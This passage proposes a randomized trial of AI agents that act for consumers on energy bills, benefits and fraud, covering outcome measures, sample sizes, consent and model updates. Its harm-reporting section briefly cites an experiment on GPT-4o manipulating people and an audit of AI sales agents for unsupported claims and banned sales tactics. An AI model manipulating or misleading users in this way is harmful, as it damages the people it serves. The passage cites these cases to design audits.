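Researchers would randomly assign each person to one of three groups:

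- no extra help beyond what anyone can already get;
- a consumer-side agent, with someone to help set it up;
- a human adviser who does the same jobs.

The adviser group matters because an agent that does better than no help may still be a poor use of public money. *Increasing SNAP Enrollment Among Eligible Medicaid Beneficiaries* (Lollo, Ndumele and Wallace, 2026) describes a planned trial in Connecticut in which 250,000 households will receive no contact, a text message with a link, or a text message offering help from a person. This shows that researchers can include human help on a large scale, and adding an agent to a trial like this would be fairly easy. A letter with a phone number would be another useful group to include, because letters worked well in the Ofgem trials.

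The researchers would then measure:

| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Money | Bills, benefits, fees and fraud losses from bank and supplier records, minus the cost of the agent |
| Errors | Advisers who don't know which group a person was in check contracts and forms against what that person wanted |
| Stress | A standard questionnaire at the start and every three months |
| Real autonomy | An interviewer shows the person what the helper left out and why, and asks whether they accept the reasons |
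| Felt autonomy | The person says how far recent choices felt like their own |
| Skill | After the help stops, the person picks between invented tariffs and looks for a mistake in a recommendation |

The trial needs both autonomy measures, since a user can have either kind of autonomy without the other. One weakness of the interview is that people who have just learned there was a cheaper deal may insist they would have wanted to see it, so the interviewer should also ask the same questions of people who had a human adviser.

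*Agentic AI and consumers* warns that long reliance on an agent may make people worse at spotting its errors, which is why the skill test includes a mistake to find. Everyone should also take the test at the start to give researchers a baseline. How people use the agent may affect their results. In the experiment behind *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, people did substantially better at follow-up if they had combined AI help with their own sustained effort.

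A trial of a consumer-side agent should make the user's welfare its main outcome and report the provider's income next to it. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) sketches a trial comparing an AI adviser on the buyer's side with sales agents. Its main outcomes are purchases and revenue, which is reasonable for a shop, and it includes returns and complaints only as safeguards.

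The trial should last at least 15 months. An energy contract usually runs for a year, and the trial needs to include the renewal, when the agent has to detect that circumstances have changed. For the last two months, participants would go without the agent to test how they manage.

An independent team should publish its trial plan before recruiting anyone, hold the data and have the right to publish whatever it finds. The provider shouldn't know which accounts belong to the trial, because it could then give them better service than other users.

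### How many people?

Suppose the trial is looking for an average saving of £30 a year. People's savings vary widely, with a standard deviation of £150. The usual formula is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the agent has no effect. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance, known as its power, of detecting the £30 saving if it is real. The result is 2 × 7.84 × 25, or 392 people in each group. Comparing people who use an agent with people who get no help therefore takes 784 people, and adding a group with human advisers brings the total to 1,176.

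Those are minimums. In the caseworker pilot, about a third of the people with access never used the chatbot. If the same happened here, and the agent saved £30 only for the 65% who used it, the average saving across the agent group would be £19.50. Detecting that would take 928 people per group. The analysis should include non-users, because the people who never get the agent working are probably the ones struggling most.

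Finding out who benefits takes many more people. Suppose the question is whether the agent saves bereaved people £30 more, or £30 less, than people in debt, and the trial has equal numbers of each. Each group's estimate uses only half the sample, which doubles its variance, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again. The trial therefore needs four times as many people, or 3,136 just to compare the agent with no help. A trial of 784 could easily find a good average saving and miss a pattern like the one in Kenya.

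A result of "no significant difference" in a small trial doesn't show that an agent is as good as an adviser, because the trial may have been too small to detect a difference. Researchers should decide in advance how much worse the agent could be and still count as good enough. If they allow a shortfall of £30 a year and the two are really equal, they again need about 392 people per group. If they allow only £15, they need 1,568 per group.

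### Reporting harm

Some harms are too rare to measure reliably with any of these sample sizes. If none of the 392 people with an agent loses money to a fraud it should have stopped, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 130. At that rate, more than 7,000 people in a million users would be harmed. Providers would therefore have to keep reporting serious harm after the trial ends.

An independent committee should be able to stop the agent during the trial. *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a field study of AI sales agents, describes a method for finding problems that users don't report. Auditors who didn't know which agent was involved checked thousands of conversations for unsupported claims, banned sales tactics and failures to hand over to a person. They also read every conversation that had drawn a complaint. A trial of consumer-side agents should audit actions in the same way,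 including forms, payments and what the agent told sellers about the user.

By design, that study also did not ask about or infer visitors' health or financial hardship. This protected their privacy but makes it hard to know whether the agent treated people in difficulty worse. The GPT-4o manipulation experiment excluded people who were ill, for equally good reasons. If every study makes choices like these, vulnerable consumers will first encounter these agents as ordinary customers, with nobody checking what happens to them.

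### Consent from people who are exhausted

Someone who approves whatever appears on a screen may also sign whatever a researcher gives her. The researcher could explain the trial by phone, ask her to describe it in her own words, and wait a day or two before accepting her agreement. She should be able to reconsider after a few weeks, and to leave with a simple phone call. Researchers should also be careful about payment, because £100 for taking part is hard to refuse for someone who has no food at home.

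People who lack the capacity to consent need a separate study with stronger safeguards. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act allows research involving them only under strict conditions, such as consulting someone who cares for the participant and respecting any sign that the participant objects.

Suppose a researcher checking records sees that a widow in the group without extra help is about to miss the deadline for her bereavement payment. Saying nothing would avoid biasing the comparison, but I don't think any decent ethics committee would allow it. The researcher should tell her, record the intervention, and accept that the trial will slightly understate how much the agent helps.

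### When the model changes halfway through

The provider will almost certainly replace the underlying model at least once in 15 months. Freezing the version makes the result easier to interpret, but by the time the result is published, it will describe a product that is no longer sold. Participants would also miss any security fixes, which is hard to justify if their agent can make payments.

It makes more sense to let the agent change as it would for ordinary customers, and to record every version. The trial should recruit people to every group each month, so that researchers can compare users of each version with people who had no agent at the same time. This comparison also accounts for changes in energy prices, which affect everyone at once. Each version will have too few users to give a reliable result on its own.

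Benchmarks and simulated users become useful again for testing updates. Before each update, the independent team could run the new version through a fixed set of cases, including one where somebody in the household has died and one where an instruction contradicts an old preference. If the new version does worse, the trial should stay on the old one until the provider fixes the problem. The fall in Claude's scores on social boundaries is a good reason to run these checks even when the new model is better at everything else.
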